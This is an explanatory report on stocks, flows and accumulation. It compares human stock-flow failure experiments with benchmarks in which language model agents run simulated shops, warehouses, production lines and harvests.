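# Do language model agents mismanage slowly changing stocks?

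## Stocks, flows and what counts as mismanaging them

A stock is a quantity that accumulates and changes only through its inflows and outflows. Examples are the inventory in a warehouse, the cash in a bank account, the fish in a lake and the goodwill of a firm's customers. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains, such as sales per day or catch per year. Running almost anything for more than a few days means managing stocks, and people often do it badly. Researchers now give language models this work in simulated shops and warehouses that operate for weeks or months. Whether the models make the same mistakes as people is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a mistake.

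One line of arithmetic governs every stock:

S(t+1) = S(t) + inflow − outflow

Here S(t) is the stock at the start of a period, and the flows are the amounts that enter and leave during it. A shop that opens with 80 crates, takes delivery of 30 and sells 45 will open the next day with 65. The manager can change the stock only by changing the flows and waiting. Martinez-Moyano (2026), in *Modeling the dynamics of complex systems*, describes stocks as the source of a system's inertia and memory. Today's level is the result of all past inflows and outflows, and a single good day changes it very little.

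Delay and feedback make a stock harder to manage. A delay is a lag between a cause and its effect, or between an event and the news of it. For example, goods ordered today arrive in three weeks, and a customer the shop let down last month orders less this month. Feedback is a loop in which a change in a quantity causes another change in the same quantity. Reinforcing loops amplify the original change, and balancing loops counteract it. A fish population has both, since more fish spawn more young until crowding slows the growth.

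### A harvest that gives no warning

Suppose a manager fishes a lake that can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish. Without fishing, the stock S grows each year by 0.4·S·(1 − S/1000) tonnes. Growth is small when there are few fish to breed, and small again when the lake is nearly full. It peaks at half capacity, where 500 tonnes of fish add 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 tonnes a year. The lake starts at exactly that level, and the manager takes 110 tonnes every year:

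S(t+1) = S(t) + 0.4·S(t)·(1 − S(t)/1000) − 110

In the first year the harvest exceeds the growth by only 10 tonnes, so the stock ends the year at 490. The rest of the path, in tonnes rounded to whole numbers, looks like this:

| Year | Stock at start of year | Growth during year | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 110 |
| 5 | 459 | 99 | 110 |
| 10 | 401 | 96 | 110 |
| 15 | 317 | 87 | 110 |
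| 18 | 234 | 72 | 110 |
| 20 | 149 | 51 | 110 |
| 21 | 89 | 33 | 110 |
| 22 | 12 | 5 | 16 |

The catch is 110 tonnes a year for 21 years. In year 22 the manager catches all the fish left in the lake, which come to 16 tonnes. The decline accelerates because, below 500 tonnes, each tonne lost reduces the next year's growth and so widens the gap between catch and growth. That gap is 10 tonnes in year 1, 14 in year 10 and 77 in year 21. The stock falls by 113 tonnes in the first ten years and by 298 in the next ten.

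The catch record contains no trace of any of this. It is the same number 21 times over, and no forecasting method, however clever, could get a warning out of it. The warning is in the stock, which has already lost 23% of its starting level by the end of year 10. (Real boats usually have to work harder as the fish thin out, so a real manager would have some hint from fuel and hours. The example leaves that out.)

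A manager could instead take 20% of the stock at the start of each year. At 500 tonnes the catch is 100, which equals the growth, so the stock stays at 500. If a bad winter cuts the stock to 400, the catch falls to 80 while the stock grows by 96, so it recovers. With a fixed catch of 100, the catch would exceed that growth and the stock would keep falling. A manager who switches to the 20% rule after ten years of taking 110 can catch only 77 tonnes the next year, but the stock recovers from then on.

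After 20 years, though, the fixed harvest has landed 2,200 tonnes and the 20% rule only 2,000. The rule's total does not exceed the fixed harvest's until year 24, so counting only the fish landed by year 20 would rank the two managers in the wrong order.

### What an agent sees and what it keeps

A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly reads observations, calls tools and takes actions in an environment. In the notation of *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), the model writes a thought r(t) at step t, then chooses an action a(t), and the environment returns an observation o(t). At each step the model works from its context, which consists of the standing instructions, the task, and the record of every earlier thought, action and observation. The stock is in the environment, so the agent knows its level only if an observation includes it or the agent works it out from the recorded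 flows.

That record does not last forever. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers published by the AI company Anthropic, explains that models recall things less accurately as the context fills up, well before it reaches its hard limit. One remedy is compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. The guide calls compaction "lossy by design" and warns that it can drop details whose importance shows only later. A slow decline is such a detail. The lake's stock falls by a little over 2% a year in the first five years, and no single reading seems worth including in a summary. Another remedy is to clear old tool results, on the reasoning that the agent can call the tool again. That works for a document but less well for a gauge, because a tool that reports today's stock may not return last month's.

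Memory files carry information past these limits. They are ordinary text files outside the context that the agent writes and later reads back. The documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool* includes the model's instructions, which are to look at the memory directory before doing anything else and to assume that the context might vanish at any moment. If it does, the agent loses whatever it did not write down.

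*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a test that depends heavily on such notes. A model buys fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days, and each day starts a new conversation. The agent gets a status dashboard, the buyer's instructions and its own notebook of at most 16 files and 32,000 bytes. It can make up to 60 tool calls to query sales records, inspect suppliers' quotes, place orders and edit the notes. Business records carry over from day to day, but the agent loses any reasoning it didn't write in the notebook.

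Work of this sort is a long-horizon task, which involves many successive decisions, with early choices changing later conditions. In *KiranaBench*, Churiwal, Arora and colleagues (2026) had language models run a simulated Indian general store for 30 days. They say such tasks are hard because the effects of an action may arrive late and because the agent has to stay coherent over a long series of interactions.

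### The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

The claim to test is that language model agents neglect a slowly changing stock while they optimise a salient flow, as the manager of the lake does. People make similar mistakes. *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2009) gave the name "stock-flow failure" to people's difficulty inferring how even simple stocks behave. In Erling Moxnes's experiments, people overused simulated natural resources even though they were the only users. Neither result is much evidence about language models, which may fail for other reasons or in other situations.

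A poor final score is weak evidence that an agent mismanages slowly changing stocks, because many other things can cause one. In KiranaBench, each supplier reads one language and refuses e-mails in any other, and Hindi-speaking suppliers refused 42% of Gemma 4's e-mails for this reason. A shop can therefore run out of rice because its manager misjudged the stock or because the order was in English. A good final score can also mislead, as the lake at year 20 shows. Bansal and colleagues guard against this by deducting from the final profit a reserve for customers whose orders have shrunk, and by writing down any remaining stock that will not sell before it spoils.

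An agent's score is hard to interpret without a reference policy, which is a non-LLM decision rule run in the same environment. Churiwal and colleagues ran two. A scripted shopkeeper earned 103,434 rupees over the month, and a shop that nobody managed lost 114,995. The best model on average, Qwen3.8-27B, earned 13,683, and gpt-oss-20b lost 193,411. The scripted result shows that the shop can make money. The unmanaged result is more informative because it shows that gpt-oss-20b did worse than doing nothing, as it kept ordering and paying for goods it could not sell. But the scripted shopkeeper reads the stock directly and writes to every supplier in the right language, while the model in the manager's role gets its information about the shop from other agents. Churiwal and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap between the scripted shopkeeper and the models therefore comes from differences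 in information and language.

How much the reference policy knows matters a great deal. SMB Bench has three of them:

- The Fixed Buying Rule estimates demand from the past 14 days, counts stock on hand and on the way, and orders enough to cover the delivery time plus a day and a half. It made an average profit of $6,412 a quarter.
- The Scripted Expert Buyer applies wholesalers' practices to the same data that the agent can see, and made $10,795.
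- The Perfect-Foresight Solver knows the future, and made $16,923.

An agent may do worse than the solver without having done anything wrong. The fixed rule is a weaker benchmark, only a few lines of arithmetic with no memory or judgement, yet 13 of the 16 models that Bansal and colleagues tested did worse than it on average.

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, press this point further than anyone else. Their agent restocks an electronics importer for 26 weeks while six hidden conditions, such as the health of a supplier or congestion at a port, change behind the weekly figures. If the reference policy can see those conditions, they argue, its lead over the agent mixes "did not know" with "knew but did not act". So they built one that receives the same weekly dashboard as the agent. It keeps a running probability for each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks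 the cheapest action. At the other end of the scale they put a base-stock policy, a rule that orders enough each week to bring stock on hand plus goods on the way up to a fixed target, whatever the warning signs. An agent's skill is then

skill = (cost of base-stock policy − cost of agent) / (cost of base-stock policy − cost of informed policy)

In one run, the base-stock policy cost $9,101, the informed policy $6,932 and the model, Claude Sonnet 5, $8,539. The model therefore saved $562 relative to the base-stock policy, about a quarter (0.26) of the $2,169 that the informed policy saved by reading the symptoms carefully. This comparison is fairer than most, but the informed policy uses the true odds that a port will clog or a supplier will fail, while the model gets only a description in words. Lacking those odds could explain some of the model's shortfall.

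Even a fair gap in cost does not establish that an agent neglects a stock. We also need to know whether its actions respond to the stock. Bansal and colleagues run each business in matched versions that look identical to the buyer on the first day. In one version, short deliveries gradually drive customers away, and in the normal version they do not. An agent that behaves the same in both is not reacting to the loss. They can also rebuild any morning exactly and try a different order, which tests whether the action the agent passed up would have paid. If all of this evidence agreed, it would support the claim. An agent that loses money by buying more protection for its stock than the protection is worth would count against the claim, even if its score were equally bad.

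### Five places where control can fail

If an agent lets a stock run down when a competent rule with the same information would not have, the failure could have occurred at any of several steps, from reading the dashboard to placing the order, and each calls for a different fix.

The agent may infer the stock wrongly. With only catches and a growth formula, the lake's manager would have to use the accumulation equation to update the stock estimate each year, and an error in one year's estimate would carry into the next.

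An agent may miscount delayed arrivals. The supply line, meaning goods ordered but not yet received, can be larger than the stock on the shelf. In STOCKTAKE, normal demand averages 20 units a week and the usual sea route takes three weeks, so an importer who orders just enough to keep up has about 60 units at sea. The importer will order the same goods twice if it forgets those units, and will run out if it counts on them when the port is blocked.

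When a shelf is empty in SMB Bench, the sales log does not record the shoppers who wanted something from it, so demand looks lower than it was. Customer goodwill is also a stock, and it declines for weeks before the effect appears in orders. The agent has to suspect a loss that it cannot see in any single observation, which is a different skill from adding up visible flows.

An agent can also state the right diagnosis but not take the action it calls for, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. This gap isn't visible in final costs, so Deb and Krishnan require a written explanation with every weekly order, giving 26 statements per run to compare with what the agent bought.

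Finally, an agent may act correctly for a while and then stop. *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a paper on memory for long-running agents, uses the term "behavioral state decay" and proposes using memory to keep the information that decisions depend on in use. In the lake, a single lapse does little harm: a manager following the 20% rule who takes 110 tonnes in one year leaves 490, and the stock recovers under the rule. If the manager goes back to taking 110 tonnes every year, the 21-year decline starts again, and the catches would look excellent for most of it.

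## Inferring the level of a stock from its flows

When a stock isn't measured directly, its manager has to infer its level from its inflows and outflows. This takes only addition and subtraction, and many of the questions psychologists use to study the skill take even less. But educated adults get most of them wrong. Language models also have trouble with some versions, though they seem to fail for different reasons.

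### The bathtub and the department store

In 2000 Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave graduate students at MIT a picture of a bathtub, with graphs of the water flowing in and draining out. The students had to sketch how the amount of water in the tub changed over time. *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems* (Cronin and Gonzalez, 2007) reports that only 36% got it right.

Sterman later devised a task that needs no drawing. Participants see a graph of how many people enter and leave a department store each minute for half an hour. They answer two questions about the flows, when the most people entered and when the most left, to show that they can tell the two apart. They also answer two questions about the stock, when the most people were in the store and when the fewest were. In Sterman's group, again MIT graduate students, 94% answered the flow questions correctly and 42% answered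 the stock questions correctly.

Cronin and colleagues repeated the task with 173 students at the start of a graduate course, all of whom had taken calculus. About 96% found the minute when the most people entered, but only 44% found the minute when the store was fullest, and 31% found when it was emptiest. Finding the fullest minute takes no arithmetic. The store fills while the line for people entering is above the line for people leaving, so it is fullest where the lines cross.

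The most common wrong answers follow a pattern, which is easier to see in a shorter version that the same researchers used. The flows below are theirs. Suppose that the store has 50 people in it at the start:

| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net flow | In the store at end of minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 51 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 56 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 57 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | 59 |
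| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 60 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | 62 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 62 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | 60 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | 51 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | 47 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | 42 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | 38 |

The store is fullest in minutes 6 and 7, just before people start to leave faster than they arrive, and emptiest at the end. Many people mistakenly assume that a stock's path should resemble the path of its inflow or net flow, an error called the correlation heuristic. They say the store is fullest in minute 2, when the net inflow is largest, although it gains six more people afterwards. They say it is emptiest in minute 9, when the net outflow is largest, although it still holds 51 people at the end of that minute, one more than it started with.

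In the half-hour version, 29% of the students made the first of these mistakes and 30% the second. Hardly anyone chose the minute when the most people entered (3.5%) or left (1.7%), so most of them saw that both flows matter but missed that a small net inflow still raises the stock. Another 17% said it was impossible to tell when the store was fullest, and 25% said the same about when it was emptiest. They may have been thinking of the unknown number of people inside at the start. That number changes the level but not the timing. If the store started with 500 people instead of 50, every figure in the last column would be 450 higher and the peak would come at the same time.

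The heuristic is sometimes right by accident. When a net inflow grows exponentially, the stock does too, so the two curves have the same shape. In other cases the heuristic misleads, as with a national debt, which keeps rising while the deficit shrinks because any deficit adds to the debt. Someone who applied the heuristic to the lake's constant catch would also wrongly conclude that the fish population was constant.

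### Ruling out the excuses

Cronin and colleagues tested several charitable explanations for these results, including that half an hour of data might be too much to hold in mind and that people might be bad with graphs. They gave the 12 minutes in the table above to a later class of the same course, as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a paragraph of text. With the line graph, 52% found the fullest minute, which was not reliably better than with the longer line graph. The bar graph gave the best result, 69%, but its advantage over the line graph was also within the range of chance. The table (54%) and the text (47%) were no improvement on the graphs.

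An unfamiliar setting doesn't seem to explain the errors. In one experiment, 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University answered questions about a bathtub, the gap between their car and the one in front, or the number of people in a shop. Most people have more experience with the first two, but the choice of story made no reliable difference, and only 28% of the students overall could tell when the stock peaked. With 13 to 18 students per story, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But Cronin and Gonzalez had already tried a bank account with 81 students, and that didn't help either.

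Incentives did not help either. In another experiment, 32 undergraduates could leave as soon as they had answered every question correctly, but otherwise had to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16% identified the minute when the stock was highest, compared with 19% of a group without this incentive. The experimenters then marked the wrong answers and let the students try again. By the end of the hour, 81% and 84% had answered the two stock questions correctly. Some of the improvement may have come from guessing, since each rejected answer left fewer plausible minutes to try.

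In the simplest and most telling experiment, 37 undergraduates were told that a store starts empty and that every minute 10 people enter and 5 leave. They were asked how many people are in the store after each of the first five minutes. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, but 18 students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the net flow. The researchers had meant the exercise as a warm-up to remind students of something they already knew. Afterwards the students answered the usual four questions about a five-minute graph. None of the 18 correctly identified the minute when the most people were in the store, compared with 53% of the 19 who had got the warm-up right.

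These questions are all about single moments, so they cannot show whether people picture the whole path of the stock wrongly. To find out, Cronin and colleagues had 282 graduate students draw the number of people in the store over time beneath various graphs of the flows. About 54% drew the right shape. Of the wrong drawings, 71% copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow. In one version, the number leaving was constant and the number entering rose in a straight line above it, so the store filled faster and faster. More than half the students got this version wrong, nearly all of them by drawing a straight line.

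### A faulty principle or a misleading question

Cronin and colleagues conclude that many people do not grasp the principle of accumulation at all. Cronin and Gonzalez had earlier attributed more of the errors to the graph, which they thought drew attention to the peaks in the flows and away from the stock.

In the experiment with four displays, the display changed which wrong answers people gave, but about as many people went wrong with the table as with the line graph. Among those who misjudged the fullest minute, 44% of the line-graph group chose the minute with the largest net inflow, compared with 3% of the table group, presumably because the largest net inflow is hard to spot in a column of figures. Those who went wrong with the table more often picked some other minute or replied that nobody could tell. So the graph seems to make one wrong answer tempting to people who would have been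 wrong anyway, and the correlation heuristic looks more like a symptom of not understanding accumulation than its cause.

Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, tested the graph more directly. To find the emptiest minute, one has to judge whether the area between the two curves is bigger before or after they cross. They showed 957 people recruited online 18 versions of the graph and asked which area was bigger. People were right about 98% of the time. On the stock questions that followed, they scored 18% and 13%, and those who had judged the areas more accurately did no better. Changing where the curves crossed, or how lopsided the areas were, made no difference. People could evidently compare the areas but didn't know what the comparison meant for the stock.

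The opposing case rests on a distinction between local processing (attending to details) and global processing (attending to the overall shape). Fischer and Gonzalez (2013), in *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions*, suspected that a question such as "during which minute were the most people in the store?" makes people look for a single point. They asked 148 people the usual questions, along with new ones about whether the number of people in the store was increasing, decreasing or stable over the first 14 minutes and over the rest. People answered the usual questions correctly 20% and 16% of the time, and the new ones 57% and 77% of the time.

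Much of this large difference comes from the new questions being easier. They have three possible answers, so guessing would score 33%. They also split the half hour where the curves cross, and finding that point is most of what the original question requires. The 57% seems odd to me.

 Over those 14 minutes more people enter than leave, and 43% of the participants still did not answer that the number inside was increasing.

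Fischer and Gonzalez also tried to change participants' frame of mind before the task. Some described the overall shape of American states on a map, while others described where the capital was or named something typical of the state. Among those who got the usual questions first, 24% of the people who had described shapes found the minute when the stock was highest, compared with 12% of the others. For the minute when it was lowest, the figures were 18% and 7%. Both differences fell just short of statistical significance, and people who got the easier questions first showed no such effect.

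*Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reports a firmer result from 400 participants. Those who answered an analytical question right before the department store task were significantly more likely to get the stock questions right. Analytical thinking and taking in the big picture may both stop people from answering with the most noticeable peak in the graph, even though they sound like opposites. Simply motivating people to try harder does not have this effect, judging by the students who could have gone home early.

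Wording and frame of mind therefore matter somewhat, especially for people who know the principle but fail to apply it. But they can't explain the students who counted 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, because that exercise had no peak to distract anyone and asked for the stock minute by minute.

### Language models and running totals

An agent usually reads its flows as numbers in text, so a graph's appearance is unlikely to mislead it. But it is weak at keeping a running total without writing it down. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested 18 language models on sequences of updates to a number, without letting them write out the intermediate values. The models got 84.9% of single-step sums right. When they had to give one number after three to seven updates, they got 31.7% right. With 50 or more updates, no model exceeded 10%.

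Some decline is inevitable, because an error in any step makes the total wrong. A model that got each step right 84.9% of the time, independently of the others, would get all the steps right 61% of the time for three steps, 44% for five and 32% for seven. The measured score for the whole range of lengths is as low as this calculation gives for the longest items. Chaining the steps therefore seems to cause errors beyond those in the individual sums.

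The models failed differently from the people Cronin and colleagues studied. The models had instructions to update a number and lost track of it, whereas the students often did not realise that there was a number to update. The models' failure is also easier to fix. When Hou and colleagues gave models identical items under different rules about what they could write, accuracy changed substantially. An agent that writes down yesterday's level has one sum to do each morning. An agent that tries to reconstruct the level from 90 days of sales and deliveries without writing anything down is in the range where every model failed. Agents can normally write, and often run code as well, so the main risk is that they won't use these abilities to track the level.

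An exam is a reasonable way to test whether models know the principle, which is a separate question. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas gave three models the midterm and final exams that 28 students had taken at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. System dynamics is the study of stocks, flows and feedback, so the exams cover this subject. Each model received the exam as a file with a one-line instruction to answer the questions, and the course instructor marked the results.

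| | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm, overall | 78 | 76 | 60 | 67 |
| Final, overall | 72 | 76 | 67 | 59 |
| Midterm: drawing a stock from its flows, and the reverse | 80 | 60 | 13 | 91 |
| Midterm: possible behaviours of a one-stock model | 75 | 100 | 45 | 68 |
| Final: criticising equations | 87 | 93 | 87 | 34 |

Older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini did better than the average student overall, and far better at criticising equations. The question about a one-stock model resembles the lake case. The inflow and one outflow are proportional to the stock, a second outflow is constant, and the examinee has to list what could happen. Gemini got full marks on this question.

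The drawing question resembles the bathtub task, and all three models scored below the class on it. They lost marks mostly for describing the curve in words when the question asked for a plot, so the low marks are mainly evidence about drawing rather than stock-flow reasoning. Çetiner and colleagues judged most of the descriptions reasonable and noted that better prompting might have produced the graphs, since they deliberately kept instructions to a minimum.

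The students' score of 91 was their best result on the midterm, on the kind of question that most people who have not taken such a course get wrong. The comparison is loose because the classes and questions differ, but it suggests that people can learn the principle. Cronin and colleagues hoped that interactive simulations, in which people set a flow and watch the stock respond, would help people learn it.

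### Steering a process for 25 days

*Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?*, a pilot study for the 2026 System Dynamics Conference, gave ChatGPT agents a process to manage over time instead of a fixed exam question. The agent plays a production manager. Material enters a first stock, passes to a second and leaves as finished output, so the system has two stocks and three flows. Once a day for 25 days, the agent sets the rate at which material enters, trying to make the output rate match a target.

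The ChatGPT agents did better than people given the same job, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule that properly accounts for Little's Law. The study's abstract gives this ranking without the sample size or how large the differences were.

Little's Law is a result from the mathematics of queues. Over the long run, the average number of items in a process equals the average rate at which they pass through multiplied by the average time each one spends inside:

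items in process = rate × time in process

Suppose material spends an average of three days in the first stage and two in the second, and the target is 100 units a day. The process then has to hold 100 × 5 = 500 units, 300 in the first stage and 200 in the second. If it holds only 250, split in the same proportion, it produces 50 a day, and the manager has to fill it up before it can produce 100.

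A manager who watches only the output will see a shortfall of 50 and raise the input by 50. The next day the output is still 50, because the extra material has not come through, so the manager raises the input by another 50, and continues to adjust it each day by the gap between target and output. A manager who knows Little's Law puts in 300 units on the first day, which replaces the 50 that leave and brings the total to 500. From then on this manager replaces only what leaves. If each day a third of the first stock moves on and half of the second leaves, the two managers get these results:

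| Day | Output, chasing the target | Units in process, chasing the target | Output, filling to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 250 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| 3 | 58 | 400 | 92 |
| 4 | 76 | 533 | 99 |
| 5 | 102 | 672 | 100 |
| 6 | 129 | 784 | 100 |
| 7 | 152 | 840 | 100 |
| 8 | 165 | 820 | 100 |

On day 4, the first manager makes a mistake and does not recover from it. The process already holds more than the 500 units it needs, but the output is only 76, so the manager puts in another 215. By day 9 the manager has cut the input to almost nothing, and on day 12 the output is back below the target. Someone who fully understood this explanation could still make the same mistake under pressure, because the job is to keep the output at the target.

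The second manager multiplies once at the start and subtracts once a day. If the rule in the pilot was about as difficult, the arithmetic is very unlikely to have held the ChatGPT agents back.

### Whether understanding helps with control

Outperforming people at tasks like this is a modest achievement, because many people do worse than a simple rule. In *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, Strohhecker had business students run the production of a pump part for 26 simulated weeks. New batches took until the fourth week to reach the warehouse, and customers who received late deliveries ordered less afterwards. Producing whatever customers had ordered that week would have cost €146,905, and 33 of the 72 players with usable results did worse. A rule that adjusts production to the gaps in both stocks, with settings tuned to the game, would have cost about €8,500 less than producing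 to order. One of the worst players made too few parts week after week, lost the customers and ran up costs of €754,874.

Strohhecker mainly wanted to know whether the students who understood accumulation also controlled the stock well, as most researchers had assumed. After the game the students did five pencil-and-paper exercises, including the bathtub and a version of the department store set in a bank, and scored 49% on average. Students with higher scores tended to have lower costs, but scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in cost. Once Strohhecker controlled for intelligence and for marks in economics and business courses, the effect of understanding was small and not statistically significant.

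That last step may understate the role of understanding. Only 63 students had all the necessary data, and the more intelligent ones also tended to understand accumulation, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Intelligence may also help partly by improving understanding. In *How stock-flow failure and general cognitive ability impact performance*, Strohhecker and Leyer (2019) found that general ability improved control partly through better stock-flow thinking, though its total effect was larger than that of stock-flow thinking alone. *Intelligence and (Mis)Understanding of Accumulation as Explaining Factors of Stock Management Failures* likewise found that understanding had a slightly weaker influence than intelligence. Together, the two explained less than a fifth of the differences in performance, and the study concludes that earlier work had overstated the role of understanding.

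In people, understanding how stocks accumulate only weakly predicts how well they control one. Good control also requires allowing for delays, making steady decisions and tolerating a week of poor results while the stock recovers. The evidence on models is thinner but points the same way. ChatGPT scored above the class average on the theory in one study, and ChatGPT agents did much worse than a simple rule in practice in another, though the two studies may have used different versions. Part of that shortfall could be a knowing-doing gap. Whether or not it is, a model's exam marks are a poor basis for predicting how well it will manage a warehouse or a lake.

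## Harvesting a resource that regrows

People who share a fishery may overfish even if they understand the fish population perfectly, because each keeps all of any extra catch but bears only part of the resulting loss of fish. This is known as the tragedy of the commons. Erling Moxnes, a system dynamics researcher at the University of Bergen, wanted to know whether people would overuse a resource without that incentive, so he gave each participant a resource of their own.

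In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), 83 people, most of them from Norway's fishing industry, each had exclusive rights to an identical simulated stock of previously unfished fish. On average they still built up 60% too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15% below its optimal level. The stock was far from collapse, and the excess capacity looks like the bigger mistake. Boats are also a stock, and owners who buy them while early catches are high will still have them when catches fall.

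People did much worse with reindeer, which depend on lichen for their winter food. In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, 48 people set the number of reindeer in a district where earlier overgrazing had severely depleted the lichen. They made decisions for 12 years and tried to maximise income over an indefinite future. All of them kept too many reindeer. They earned 342 million kroner on average, 29% of what the optimal policy would have yielded, and half earned less than 10% of that optimum.

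Half of the participants also received exact figures for how much lichen regrows at each thickness. They earned 509 million kroner on average, compared with 175 million for the rest. Moxnes also tested a detailed explanation of how the lichen system works, but it made no significant difference. Even with the regrowth figures, participants earned only 43% of the optimum. Moxnes thinks they used the figures to adjust a guess they had already made.

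### One pasture and one decision a year

Moxnes later reduced the problem to one stock and two flows. The participant owns a pasture and decides once a year how many reindeer to keep. The aim is to reach the largest sustainable herd as quickly as possible. Every 1,000 reindeer eat 4 mm of lichen a year. The previous owner increased the herd from 1,150 to 1,850, and the lichen shrank from 50 mm to 24.4 mm. All measurements are exact, and nothing happens by chance.

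Participants get the previous owner's records, which list the lichen and the herd for each year but not the growth. They can work that out, because growth equals the lichen eaten plus the change in thickness:

| Year | Lichen at start (mm) | Herd | Eaten (mm) | Change (mm) | Growth (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 1,150 | 4.6 | −1.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 42.1 | 1,400 | 5.6 | −1.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 34.7 | 1,650 | 6.6 | −1.8 | 4.8 |
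| 12 | 31.1 | 1,750 | 7.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 26.9 | 1,850 | 7.4 | −2.5 | 4.9 |

The lichen grows fastest, at 5 mm a year, when it is about 30 mm thick, and that growth feeds 1,250 reindeer. The new owner's lichen is already below that thickness. The best plan is to keep no reindeer in the first year, 1,056 in the second and 1,250 from then on. In *Are advice adhered to?*, Moxnes reports that 33 students who received no advice kept an average of 1,701 reindeer in the first year, and that their lichen averaged 12 mm after ten years.

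Moxnes infers that many people have a static mental model of the pasture, in which the thickness of the lichen depends directly on the current size of the herd, so that a constant herd means constant lichen. Like the correlation heuristic, this model leaves out accumulation. The records seem to support it, since the herd grew every year while the lichen shrank. An owner who relied on it and wanted 38 mm of lichen could look up the year when the lichen was last that thick and return to that year's herd of 1,550. But 1,550 reindeer eat 6.2 mm a year, and the lichen never grows by more than 5 mm a year. At the growth rates in the records, that herd would strip the pasture bare within ten years.

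A static model also explains why people cut their herds slowly. Under that model, each small cut should have stopped the lichen's decline, so people are surprised when it continues. In the district experiment, even the participants who did better mostly reacted to changes in the lichen, reducing their quotas about a year and a half after it declined.

Moxnes also tested whether advice would help, giving 134 other participants two conflicting recommendations, to keep the herd at 1,800 or to start with no reindeer. Only 8% followed the second, which was optimal, and 56% seemed unaffected by either. The first herd averaged 1,450 among participants who got the optimal advice with an argument about stocks and flows, and 1,240 among those who got it with an attack on the previous owner's greed and no analysis of the pasture.

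### People who take too little

The reindeer experiments have a weakness as evidence about depletion. The participants took over a resource that was already being overused, so anyone slow to make changes would overuse it too. Experiments that start with a full stock give different results.

Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009), in *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, gave 121 people sole ownership of a stock of 1,000 units, the most that its environment could support. They made up to 100 decisions about how much to take. If they left z units, the stock grew before the next decision by

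growth = 1.5·z·(1 − z/1000)

The resource followed the same growth law as the lake at the start of the report, but with a faster rate. Harvesting cost nothing and there was no interest to earn, so the best level to leave was the one that grew most, 500 units, which grow by 375. The optimal plan takes 500 units at first, then 375 at each later decision until the last, when it takes everything that remains, for a total of 38,125.

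About 34% of the participants tried to hold the stock or the harvest constant. Another 45% alternated between harvesting and letting the stock recover, which is known as pulse fishing, and 17% took only minimal amounts throughout. Hey and colleagues suggest that this last group may have thought that growth was proportional to the stock, so a larger stock would always grow faster. However, a full stock does not grow at all. Extreme caution can lose nearly as much of the possible harvest as immediate extinction. Someone who took 10 units each time and everything at the end would collect about 2,000 units, or 5% of the maximum, while someone who wiped out the stock with the first decision would collect 1,000.

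People's strategies also depended on the information they had. They attempted steady control most often when they had an exact reading of the stock and a tool that calculated its next level. Pulse fishing was especially common when the reading could be wrong by up to 25%.

### A field of potatoes

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests two language models on a very simple version of a similar problem. At each step, the model receives the number of potatoes in a field and replies with how many it will harvest. It is told that more potatoes will regrow if more remain, that none will regrow if none remain, and that the field can hold only so many. It is also told to avoid large variations in its harvest. Each model has 10 trials of 100 steps, with the earlier messages in a trial still in view.

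The logged stocks start at 10 and follow this rule, up to a ceiling of 20:

S(t+1) = (S(t) − harvest + 1)^1.1

Under this rule, a fuller field can always sustain a larger harvest, whereas the lake grows fastest when half full. A good manager would harvest nothing for two steps, letting the field reach 19.6 potatoes, and then take five at every step. Taking six instead of five at every step would exhaust even a full field at the tenth step. A manager who keeps the stock at 10 can take only about 2.9 a step, half of what a full field can sustain.

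Claude 3.5 Haiku was greedy and took more than was good for later harvests. It showed some restraint, though. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, note that the greedy model did not use up the resource entirely. GPT-4o mini tended to do the opposite and let the field fill up, then harvested too little. Here are parts of one of its runs:

| Steps | Potatoes harvested | Stock after regrowth |
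|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 7.2, 7.4, 6.4, 6.4, 7.7 |
| 34–39 | 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4 | 12.1, 12.7, 12.2, 14.2, 15.7, 16.4 |
| 94–99 | 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4 | 20 throughout |

GPT-4o mini made both kinds of error in this run. It took half the potatoes at the first step, when it should have waited. Much later, with the field full, it took an average of three per step when it could have taken five. It can't have misjudged the stock, because every message included the level. But its harvest followed the same cycle at 12 potatoes as at 20, so it was not responding to the stock. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect self-imitation, in which a model continues the pattern of its own earlier actions.

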